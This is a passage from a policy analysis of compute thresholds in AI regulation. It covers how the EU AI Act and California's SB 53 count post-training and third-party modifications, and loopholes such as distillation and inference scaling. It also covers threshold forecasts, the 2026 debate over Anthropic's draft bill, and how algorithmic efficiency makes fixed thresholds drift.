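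A newer study, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), looked for the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger, so the exact percentages may not carry over. The study also didn't measure how companies actually divide their compute, and performance changed little near the optimum. Still, the upward trend held, which is a reason to expect more reinforcement learning in larger models.

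The 1% figure therefore no longer justifies leaving post-training out. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, and post-training makes up a quarter of the total, the total is about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP. The model is then over the European threshold only because post-training counts. The objection about repeated fine-tuning is still good, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning by customers, whom the EU treats separately.

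Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. That looks too generous, since a post-training effort only slightly smaller than DeepSeek-R1's would fit within the 20%.

The objection about scaling laws is the hardest to answer. An operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more capability than one used for pretraining, and a single total counts them equally. One alternative is a separate, lower threshold for post-training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, one of which would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP.

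### When another company modifies the model

The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed number because training a larger model on the same extra data takes proportionally more operations.

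A company that uses more than one third of the original model's training compute to modify it must document its changes and the new training data, but not the whole model. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the company must notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties.

The one-third threshold is high. For an original model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, it is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Another company could use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to modify that model, more than the systemic-risk threshold for an entire new model, and still not count as a provider under this test. Similarly, if one company had pretrained DeepSeek-R1 and another had done the post-training, the second would have used about a quarter as much compute as the first. It would not have met the test, even though it had turned an ordinary language model into a reasoning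 model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

A company that doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it uses a fallback threshold, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. The second figure, about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is very low. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for legal, tax and other professional work that Thomson Reuters built from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model. The paper estimates the training compute at about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP by the hardware method, though the assumed utilisation alone could shift that figure by a factor of 2.2.

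Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion of its parameters on each token. By the 6ND formula, Thomson Reuters's 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP is less than a third of the model's training compute if the original developer used more than about 13.5 trillion tokens. It probably did, since two much smaller models among the Commission's examples used 36 trillion. Thomson Reuters would then not be a provider by this test. If it could not estimate the original compute, the fallback would apply and its total would be about 14 times the limit, so the rule gives modifiers a good reason to make an estimate.

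SB 53 is less clear about companies that modify another company's model. Its total includes the original training run, so a frontier model with a small change could count as a new frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The more natural reading is that a company making only small changes is not covered.

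### Four loopholes and the proposed fixes

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that could give a developer a more capable model while keeping its compute below a threshold. It was written before SB 53 became law and the Commission published its guidelines, which have since closed some of the gaps.

The simplest way to avoid a threshold is to train a model to just below it and then fine-tune heavily. Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning counted, and SB 1047 would have counted it only for models that were already covered. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They based this on the smallest improvement in loss that stands out from random variation, about 2%, which they calculated from a published scaling law to require 14.4% more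 compute. The AI Act and SB 53 now count all of a developer's own fine-tuning, which largely closes this loophole for a single company. For modifications by others, a 15% threshold would catch much more than the EU's one third. It would have caught DeepSeek-R1's post-training, had another company done it. Neither percentage would catch a modification that has a large effect but uses little compute, such as a method Pistillo and Villalobos cite that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute.

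Model expansion means adding new, untrained parameters to a trained model and continuing the training. In experiments, this took 20% to 76% less compute than training the larger model from scratch. A developer can't avoid the EU threshold by keeping each of the two training runs below it, because the EU counts compute cumulatively, including the compute behind any weights the developer starts from. To account for the compute saved, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the EU threshold for expanded models to between 2 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. This seems unwise, because many of the experiments used small, old models such as BERT and GPT-2, and a regulator that adjusted the threshold for this technique would have to do the same for every other efficient way of training.

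Using a stronger model as a teacher is a more serious gap. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and two related techniques can cut the compute needed by up to about ten times. A company could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student model that falls below. The EU excludes the teacher's training from the student's total, but it counts the compute used to generate the teacher's answers if those answers are not public. In California, training the teacher would make the company a frontier developer even if it never released the model. But the student would not be a frontier model, so the company would not have to produce a transparency report for it.

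They offer two fixes. One is to cover every student model whose teacher model was above the threshold. This would work well when a company distils its own model, since it has the compute figures for both, but badly when the teacher belongs to a competitor that keeps its compute secret. The rule would also need a minimum amount of distillation, or it would cover a university group that trains a small model on a few thousand chatbot answers. The other fix is a threshold ten times lower for distilled models, which in the EU means 10^24 FLOP. That is easy to state, but the savings they cite vary from 60% to a factor of 50, and a developer would have to admit to the distillation. Covering a company's own students looks like the better place to start.

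The last technique spends more compute on each answer without changing training, for example by having the model try a problem many times and keep the best result. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can substitute for about a 100-fold increase in training compute. They propose converting the extra inference compute into training compute, so that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could count as if it had used 10^26. They doubt that many developers would use this technique, because it makes every answer more expensive, and they expect enforcement to be difficult.

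A deeper problem with the conversion is that a developer knows its training compute in advance, but whoever runs the model can change how long it works on an answer from one request to the next. The conversion rate also depends on the task. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold regime ignores inference, and concludes that training thresholds are useful for early screening but cannot govern what happens after training. Limiting the thresholds to that role is better than adding operations that are not training to the training total.

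### Who can check a declared total

All of these rules depend on figures that companies report themselves, but outsiders hold some of the evidence.

A cloud provider can apply the hardware formula to the chips and hours that a customer rents. The result is an upper limit on the compute that counts, because the provider's records also include failed experiments, evaluations and serving users, which the law excludes. Erben and colleagues warn that the AI Act may not give the authorities a right to these records, and that cloud companies may resist sharing confidential customer information. This check is not available when a developer uses its own data centre.

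Regulators could also keep a register of large computing clusters and their owners to see who is able to train a large model, but a minimum size set too high would leave some of them out. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s. The 16,000-chip cluster in the earlier example has less than a sixth of that capacity, yet it could train a model past the European threshold in 18 days.

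Electricity use provides another rough check. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 16,000 of them running for 65 days use at most about 17 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment. Much lower metered use would cast doubt on a claim that the cluster ran at full power throughout, but meter readings can't show whether the chips were used for training or inference.

An auditor inside the company can check the total much more reliably than an outsider can. Erben and colleagues list the records needed for the hardware method: logs of chip use for the whole training period, the utilisation achieved, and the chips' peak speed in the format used. The auditor can compare the result with an estimate from the parameters and training tokens, and a large gap would need explaining. In Europe, the AI Office can demand documents for such a check. California's transparency reports don't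 have to include a compute figure, but SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify the definitions when it recommends changes to them.

None of this helps much with a training run that a company never declares. For those, Erben and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. An employee who worked on the run would know about the undeclared compute, but a surprisingly good benchmark score is weak evidence by itself, because better algorithms or distillation could also explain it.

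Researchers outside the companies have to estimate compute from public information, and their estimates are very uncertain. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips. Erben and colleagues say that training runs for leading models usually last two to four months. With utilisation between 20% and 60%, those figures imply between 8 × 10^24 and about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a sixfold range that starts below the European threshold and ends well above it. Other details, such as the number of parameters, can narrow the range, but companies often keep them secret. A regulator can use outside estimates to decide which companies to question, but not to establish that a model near the threshold has crossed it.

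## Where to set the number

Any compute threshold will misclassify some models, because compute predicts risk only loosely. Of two models trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, one may be able to plan a cyberattack while the other is an ordinary chatbot. If the threshold is low, the law covers many harmless models, and small developers pay for tests and paperwork that protect nobody, but if it is high, the law doesn't cover some dangerous models.

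### What each mistake costs

The right balance depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. Suppose that a fraction p of the models at some level of compute are dangerous, that covering a dangerous model prevents harm worth B on average, and that covering any model costs c. It is then worth covering models at that level if

p × B > c, or equivalently p > c / B

The right compute threshold depends on the duty it triggers, as some invented figures show. Suppose a reporting duty costs $100,000 per model. A report only warns the government, so suppose it prevents $100 million of harm when the model is dangerous. The duty pays for itself if more than one model in 1,000 is dangerous. A licence, which a developer must obtain before releasing a model, might cost $50 million in testing and delay and prevent $1 billion of harm when the model is dangerous. It pays for itself only if more than one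 model in 20 is dangerous. Models trained with more compute are more likely to be dangerous, so a licensing threshold should be well above a reporting threshold.

Most of a licence's cost probably comes from delay. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in Willison (2026), points out that developers earn back much of a frontier model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. Each week spent waiting for permission shortens that period.

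A low licensing threshold can also make the regulator more likely to miss dangerous models. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, warned that approval before release would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) replies that regulated industries still compete, citing San Francisco's more than 3,000 restaurants. That is a fair answer to the claim that regulation kills competition, but it doesn't address the queue. An office with 20 examiners has less time for a dangerous model if it must also review 100 harmless ones.

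Raising the threshold also carries a risk, which is greater for a licensing duty than for a reporting duty. If a dangerous model falls below a licensing threshold, the developer can release it without the check that would have stopped it, whereas a missed report only deprives the government of a warning it might not have acted on. One solution is to set different thresholds for different duties, as the EU does with 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP.

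### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

As far as the public record shows, nobody derived either figure from an estimate of when models become dangerous. Both are easier to understand in relation to the largest models of 2023.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put that at about five times the estimated compute of GPT-4, which implies roughly 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. In the data used in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), the largest model of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25. On these estimates, the order's threshold was above every leading model of the time and would apply only to a later generation. The EU's negotiators, who agreed on the AI Act that December, chose 10^25, which these estimates suggest GPT-4 had already exceeded by a factor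 of two and Gemini Ultra by a factor of five.

By the reasoning above, these thresholds seem reversed. The American order required only reports, so it could have used the lower threshold, but it was the EU that used the lower one, with heavier duties attached. The EU's rebuttal procedure partly compensates for this.

In January 2025 the Biden administration used the higher figure, 10^26, again in its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules. California, New York and South Korea have since adopted it. Kumar and Manning report that by April 2025 the frontier had already passed this threshold, with two publicly available models above 10^26 FLOP and about 30 above 10^25.

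### How many models will cross

Kumar and Manning forecast how many AI models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They fitted their forecasting model to 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 in a database of notable AI models kept by the research group Epoch AI. They left out 2024 because new models take some months to appear in the database.

The method has four steps.

1. Project the total compute used for AI. One source gave growth of 3.4 times a year and the database gave 6.3. They gave the first three times the weight of the second, which produces about 4.1 times a year.
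2. Set aside the part that goes into training released models. They assumed 40% in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to experiments, inference and other uses.
3. Divide that part among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and they assumed that later years would look similar. The largest model itself takes between 5% and 50%.
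4. Draw models at random in each size range until the compute runs out, then count those above the threshold.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

More models cross each fixed threshold every year than the year before. The choice between the two thresholds also makes less difference to a regulator's workload over time. In April 2025 the higher threshold covered one-fifteenth as many models as the lower one, but the median forecast is that it will cover about half as many by the end of 2028.

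Kumar and Manning compared these fixed numbers with a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run to date. The median number of new models it would cover stays between 14 and 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35.

Suppose the largest run takes 10% of a year's training compute, and all the models within a factor of ten of it together take 90%. Each of those models uses between 1% and 10% of the total, so there are between 9 and 90 of them. This result doesn't depend on the total, which can quadruple every year without changing the count. A stable count helps a regulator plan its staffing, but it doesn't measure danger. If models trained with one-fiftieth of the largest run's compute become able to help build a biological weapon, this threshold won't cover them.

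The forecast counts models rather than companies or legal cases, and one developer may account for a dozen of the 165. Some models will be available only in China, outside the reach of American and European law, and some image and video generators may not qualify as general-purpose under the AI Act. But the medians are probably too low, because the database includes only notable models. The forecast also leaves out versions that other companies have modified.

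The forecast has the number of models above 10^25 FLOP growing from 30 to 165 by the end of 2028, or about 60% a year, and the number above 10^26 growing from 2 to 81, or about 170% a year. At those steady rates, there would be roughly 60 models above 10^25 FLOP and 10 above 10^26 in December 2026. Nobody outside the companies can check these figures against the true counts, because developers rarely publish their compute.

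The evidence that has come out suggests that the forecast for 10^26 may be too high. Kaplan wrote on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models released this year used less than 10^26 FLOP and that outside estimates of their compute had typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate other companies' models too, then the April 2025 counts were also inflated. The largest runs don't grow smoothly either. The biggest 2024 model in the database was OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, smaller than Gemini Ultra the year before. (Kumar and Manning did set their 2024 figure to match.)

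### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

A public argument over which of the two numbers to use began in Washington in June 2026, when Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework. The framework recommended federal duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic 2026).

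Anthropic wrote a draft bill and circulated it in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. The draft classifies models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

Under the draft, a developer that crossed the threshold would face more than a reporting requirement but would not need a licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that outside evaluators would have to assess the developer's models and practices. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously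 injured.

Sacks attacked the number the day after the leak. He conceded that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation, Sacks said that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Smaller developers would therefore bear costs that rich laboratories can absorb more easily.

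Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that powerful models can fall below a higher threshold. He also said that Anthropic had called 10^26 only a starting point when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025.

Within days of the leak, Anthropic offered to change parts of the draft. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino says the draft put the June framework's ideas into legislative language, and he promises to revise the section on overriding state laws. He also says it is probably time to re-evaluate the "risk thresholds", meaning the levels of harm that the draft took from California law, such as the 50 casualties, and not the 10^25 figure.

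Sacks's two objections need separate answers. The factor of 100 is correct if the largest models use 10^27 FLOP, but a safety threshold should depend on the least compute needed to train a dangerous model, which the size of the biggest model doesn't determine. If a model trained with 7 × 10^25 FLOP can help someone attack a power grid, it is dangerous whether or not a rival has trained a model with 10^27.

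His objection about start-ups depends on whether the draft kept the financial test from the June framework. Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), a Chinese business commentary, says it did, but relies on the framework rather than the draft's text. Cimino's description of the draft as a translation makes it likely that the draft kept the test.

If the test is set there, it will affect few start-ups for now. Huxiu counts five companies that qualify: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it is "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold" of $500 million in revenue. A few AI start-ups do earn that much, but they can afford an evaluator.

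Without the financial test, Sacks has a good point. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a 10^25 run costs about $7 million, which many start-ups can raise. If evaluation and reporting cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but 25% for one earning $20 million.

Even then, "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration. Most software companies build on other companies' models and never train anything near this size. The top of Kumar and Manning's interval is 306 models by the end of 2028, and many of those will come from the same few developers.

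Kaplan's disclosure strongly supports McCandlish's reply, because some of the Claude models below 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier. SB 53 does not require a company to publish a transparency report for a model below that level, however capable it is. A federal threshold of 10^26 would repeat that mistake, and Sacks did not explain how a higher number would avoid it.

But the argument shows only that 10^26 is too high, not that 10^25 is low enough. As training methods improve, the same objection will apply to 10^25 too. Anthropic's framework acknowledges that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. It recommends that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year.

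Anthropic also has its own interest in these rules. Huxiu argues that established companies can adapt to them most cheaply, while later entrants face the full cost of safety staff, outside evaluation and reporting as soon as they qualify. Sacks makes essentially the same complaint, and it is partly fair, since a company just above $500 million in revenue would face the same duties as Google. But a threshold of 10^26 would free some of Anthropic's own models from scrutiny, so the lower number isn't simply a way to burden rivals.

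The safety advocates whom Hashim quotes criticized the draft as too weak, because evaluators could certify themselves and courts would find it hard to block a model. If they are right, crossing the threshold would burden developers less than Sacks fears, but it would also protect the public less, so both c and B in the formula would be smaller than they look. Of the two numbers, 10^25 with a financial test seems the better choice for duties of this weight. Adding real licensing powers would strengthen the case for a higher number or a better measure of risk.

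### What a revenue test changes

A revenue test spares small companies, but it also changes which dangerous models the law misses. The table applies three rules to five invented developers. The last column uses Anthropic's June proposal, which covers a developer only if it exceeds 10^25 FLOP and has either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

| Developer and model | 10^25 alone | 10^26 alone | 10^25 plus financial test |
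|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $20 million in revenue; harmless model, 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Covered needlessly | Not covered | Not covered |
| Large company with $20 billion in AI revenue; dangerous model, 7 × 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| New company with no revenue and $2 billion in research spending; dangerous model, 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Small laboratory with $40 million in revenue and $300 million in research spending; dangerous model, 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Missed | Missed |
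| Any developer; dangerous model, 8 × 10^24 FLOP | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Compared with 10^25 alone, the financial test spares the start-up a needless burden but misses the small laboratory. That trade-off may be worthwhile while dangerous models are expensive to build, because few small developers can make one, but it gets worse as training becomes cheaper. The test also exempts very different developers. One may serve a few hundred business customers through a monitored service. Another may earn almost nothing because it gives its model away, yet anyone can download that model and remove its safeguards, so the company's revenue is a poor guide to how much harm the model could do.

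A revenue threshold can also take effect too late. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, but most of the revenue from a model comes after its release, so a company could release a dangerous model before it has earned enough to come under the law. Anthropic's alternative test of $1 billion in research spending helps because companies spend that money before the revenue comes in, but SB 53 has no such alternative.

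Which companies a revenue threshold covers also depends on how revenue is defined. SB 53 counts a company's gross revenue from all sources, whereas Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI. If a carmaker with $50 billion in sales and a small AI division trained a frontier model, it would be a large developer under SB 53 but exempt under Anthropic's framework unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

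Which duties depend on the financial test matters more than the test's exact amount. California uses the test only to decide who owes the heavier duties, so a small company above 10^26 FLOP still owes the lighter ones. In Anthropic's framework, a developer that doesn't meet the financial test owes nothing. Hashim reports that the draft bill would override SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If it does so for every developer, a company with a model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $100 million in revenue and $600 million in research spending could go from light duties to none. California's arrangement fits the costs better, because a report is cheap enough to require based on compute alone, and the financial test can limit the expensive duties to companies that can afford them.

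## Why a fixed number drifts as training becomes more efficient

A compute threshold set by a legislature stays fixed while the economics of training change in two ways. Chips get cheaper, so more developers can afford a training run of a given size. Methods also improve, so a model of a given ability takes fewer operations to train. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise the threshold and better methods are a reason to lower it, though people often describe both as falling training costs.

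### Cheaper chips and better methods

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024), a study for the Center for a New American Security, projected that the compute for a 10^26 FLOP training run would cost about $155 million in 2024 and $30 million in 2029, a fall of about 28% a year. Heim and Koessler estimated $70 million for the same run, so the starting price depends heavily on assumptions. On Scharre's figures, a company with $50 million to spend on a run could not have afforded 10^26 FLOP in 2024 but could during 2027.

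As chips get cheaper, smaller companies can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, so the law covers more of them. With the same methods and data, the model is as capable and as dangerous as before. Epoch AI, whose database Kumar and Manning used for their forecast, concludes that a regulator must either cope with many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

As training methods improve, developers can train a more capable model with the same number of operations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this as reducing the training compute needed for the same level of capability, through better algorithms or data. If a model needed slightly more than 10^26 FLOP two years ago, a developer can now match it with less than 10^26 and fall outside a law that applies only above that threshold. To keep covering models that capable, the legislature would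 have to lower the threshold.

Better methods appear to reduce training costs much more than cheaper computation does. Scharre estimated that the cost of training a model at any given level of capability falls roughly 1,000-fold in five years. Cheaper computation accounts for a factor of about five, and better methods for the remaining factor of around 200. A regulator who raises the threshold to keep the workload manageable therefore worsens the more serious problem, which is that better methods allow capable models to be trained with less compute than the threshold.

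### How fast a capability falls below the line

The effect of better methods follows a simple formula:

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

If a capability initially needs C₀ of training compute, and that requirement shrinks by a factor of g each year, then after t years it needs C(t) = C₀/gᵗ. Scharre reported that algorithmic efficiency was doubling every eight to nine months. A doubling time of 8.4 months gives g = 2^(12/8.4), or about 2.7. A newer estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues gives g = 6.

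| Years after the start | Compute needed if g = 2.7 | Compute needed if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 5.1 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After two years at the slower rate, a capability that initially required compute exactly at California's threshold requires about a seventh as much, which is still above the European threshold. At the faster rate, the compute required is below both thresholds. The cost falls even further when Scharre's chip prices are included. Matching a run that cost $155 million in 2024 would cost about $11 million in 2026 at the slower rate and about $2 million at the faster one.

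The compute required for a given capability falls tenfold in about 28 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one. So if a dangerous capability first needs 10^26 FLOP, a threshold of 10^25 keeps covering it for about 15 to 28 months longer than a threshold of 10^26 would. That extra time is useful but short compared with how long legislatures take to pass or amend a law.

Researchers sometimes express this change as effective compute, which is the number of operations used multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. The laws count only the operations. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 has an effective compute, in 2024 terms, of 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP at the slower rate of efficiency gain and 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP at the faster rate. Scharre projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s the largest models would use about 1,000 times as many operations as GPT-4 but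 have about a million times GPT-4's effective compute.

Both versions of the formula give the rate at which a threshold goes out of date, whatever its starting point. They don't establish where danger begins, because that would require a C₀ for a specific capability, such as helping to build a biological weapon, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

### Where the sixfold figure comes from

To measure efficiency, researchers have to know when two models are equally capable, which is hard because models soon score close to 100% on most benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They assumed that each score follows

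score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and a sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together. On the resulting scale the original GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, at 2.65. The method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses different units.

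Next they related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

k is the capability gained from extra compute, and b is the quality of the training method. The two are hard to separate because developers usually improve their methods and use more compute at the same time. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta used the same methods and data for models of different sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute raises capability by about 0.39 units, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

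With k fixed, they could work out b for other models. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing by k converts that gain into compute:

g = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate of k is the weak point because it rests on twelve models from one company. The estimated yearly gains are fivefold and fourfold for the first two Llama families and 20-fold for Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. Their full range runs from 1 (no gain) to 50. A rate of 50 is hard to believe, because in two years it would cut the compute needed for the same performance from 10^26 FLOP to 4 × 10^22, about an eighth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. A rate of 1 is also hard to believe, given Scharre's figure and the earlier research that Ho and colleagues cite. Even a fourfold rate, the lowest of the three family estimates,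 would cut 10^26 FLOP to about 6 × 10^24 in two years, which is below the European threshold.

The sixfold figure may also be the wrong one for a regulator. It is based on the most capable models, and some of their developers used compute wastefully. Ho and colleagues also estimated the rate from the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, and got about ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. This second estimate is more useful to a regulator worried about missing a dangerous model, who needs to know the least compute that could produce one. Both estimates leave out distilled models. Since the EU doesn't count the compute used to train a teacher model toward the student model's total, the legally counted compute could fall even faster.

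### One rate for every size of model

The formula assumes that better methods help a small training run as much as a large one, and Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little or even hurt in small runs, and help more as compute grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that switching from the LSTM, an older architecture, to the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use, was equivalent to having about six times the compute in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 28 times in runs of 10^17. An extrapolation to the scale at which researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 gives about 91 times.

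If recent innovations behave like this, a rate estimated from small models understates how fast a threshold of 10^26 FLOP goes out of date at first and overstates it later. Once a capability needs only 10^24 FLOP, the next innovation applies to a smaller training run and probably saves a smaller share of the compute. The third row of the table above is therefore safer to use than the fourth, and extending the table to five or ten years would be unwise.

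Compute rules are unlikely to slow research enough to stop the drift. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and the compute their inventors needed. A cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would still have allowed half of them, and so would a limit of eight H100 chips. Existing laws are far looser than either cap.

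### Reinforcement learning

The drift formula describes a gradual decline, but some improvements come suddenly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024. This acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

On the scale of Ho and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 1.77 and its reasoning model o1, at the high setting, scores 2.28. With their average k, achieving that 0.51-unit gain through training compute alone would have taken about 21 times as much compute (between 13 and 70 times, depending on which Llama family is used to estimate k). The two models have almost the same pretraining loss, so the gain came from what OpenAI did after pretraining and from longer reasoning before each answer.

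Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, had the same pretraining loss of 0.279. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5.

The legal totals count an operation in reinforcement learning the same as one in pretraining, so two models that each total 8 × 10^25 FLOP could be a generation apart in capability.

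The timing also differs between companies. In a recent entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that only OpenAI accelerated in 2024, and that Anthropic had a similar doubling of speed only in late 2025. The suggested explanation is that Anthropic began large-scale training for reasoning later. Others credit the second acceleration to AI agents that help with research. Either way, adjusting a threshold by a steady percentage each year would have been wrong for both companies, at different times.

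### Computation at the time of use

A model's abilities also depend on how much compute it uses after training. The model described earlier has 400 billion parameters and took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It performs two operations per parameter for each token, so a short answer of 500 tokens takes 4 × 10^14 FLOP. If the model first reasons for 50,000 tokens, the answer takes 100 times as much compute, and 100 such attempts take 4 × 10^18 FLOP. This is 10,000 times the compute for the short answer, but only about one nine-millionth of the training compute.

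Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognise. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of writing a working attack on some piece of software. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

An attacker can run each program and keep the one that works. This method helps much less with a laboratory procedure, because each test takes weeks and costs money. The effect on risk therefore varies by threat.

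A model that a regulator reasonably ignored at release may become dangerous without further training, because users can add this computation later. Ho and colleagues warn that benchmark scores often depend heavily on how much computation the tester allowed, so the index mixes the effects of training with the effects of the computation used for each answer.

Extra computation at the time of use is too expensive to apply to every request from millions of users, but a well-funded attacker can afford it for a handful of important problems. It therefore matters more for rare, high-value attacks than for everyday misuse.

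### Frontier models below 10^26

Until December 2026, outsiders had little direct evidence of how far these changes had gone. The best evidence so far is Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released this year used less than 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who had defended the lower threshold against Sacks, added that many used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, cites a clarification by McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. So the models did not fall below the threshold merely because Anthropic had left out the later stages of training.

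Kaplan attributes the growth in capabilities mostly to algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that its share was only a little over half. On their scale, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have supplied about 0.3 of that. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60% or 80%.

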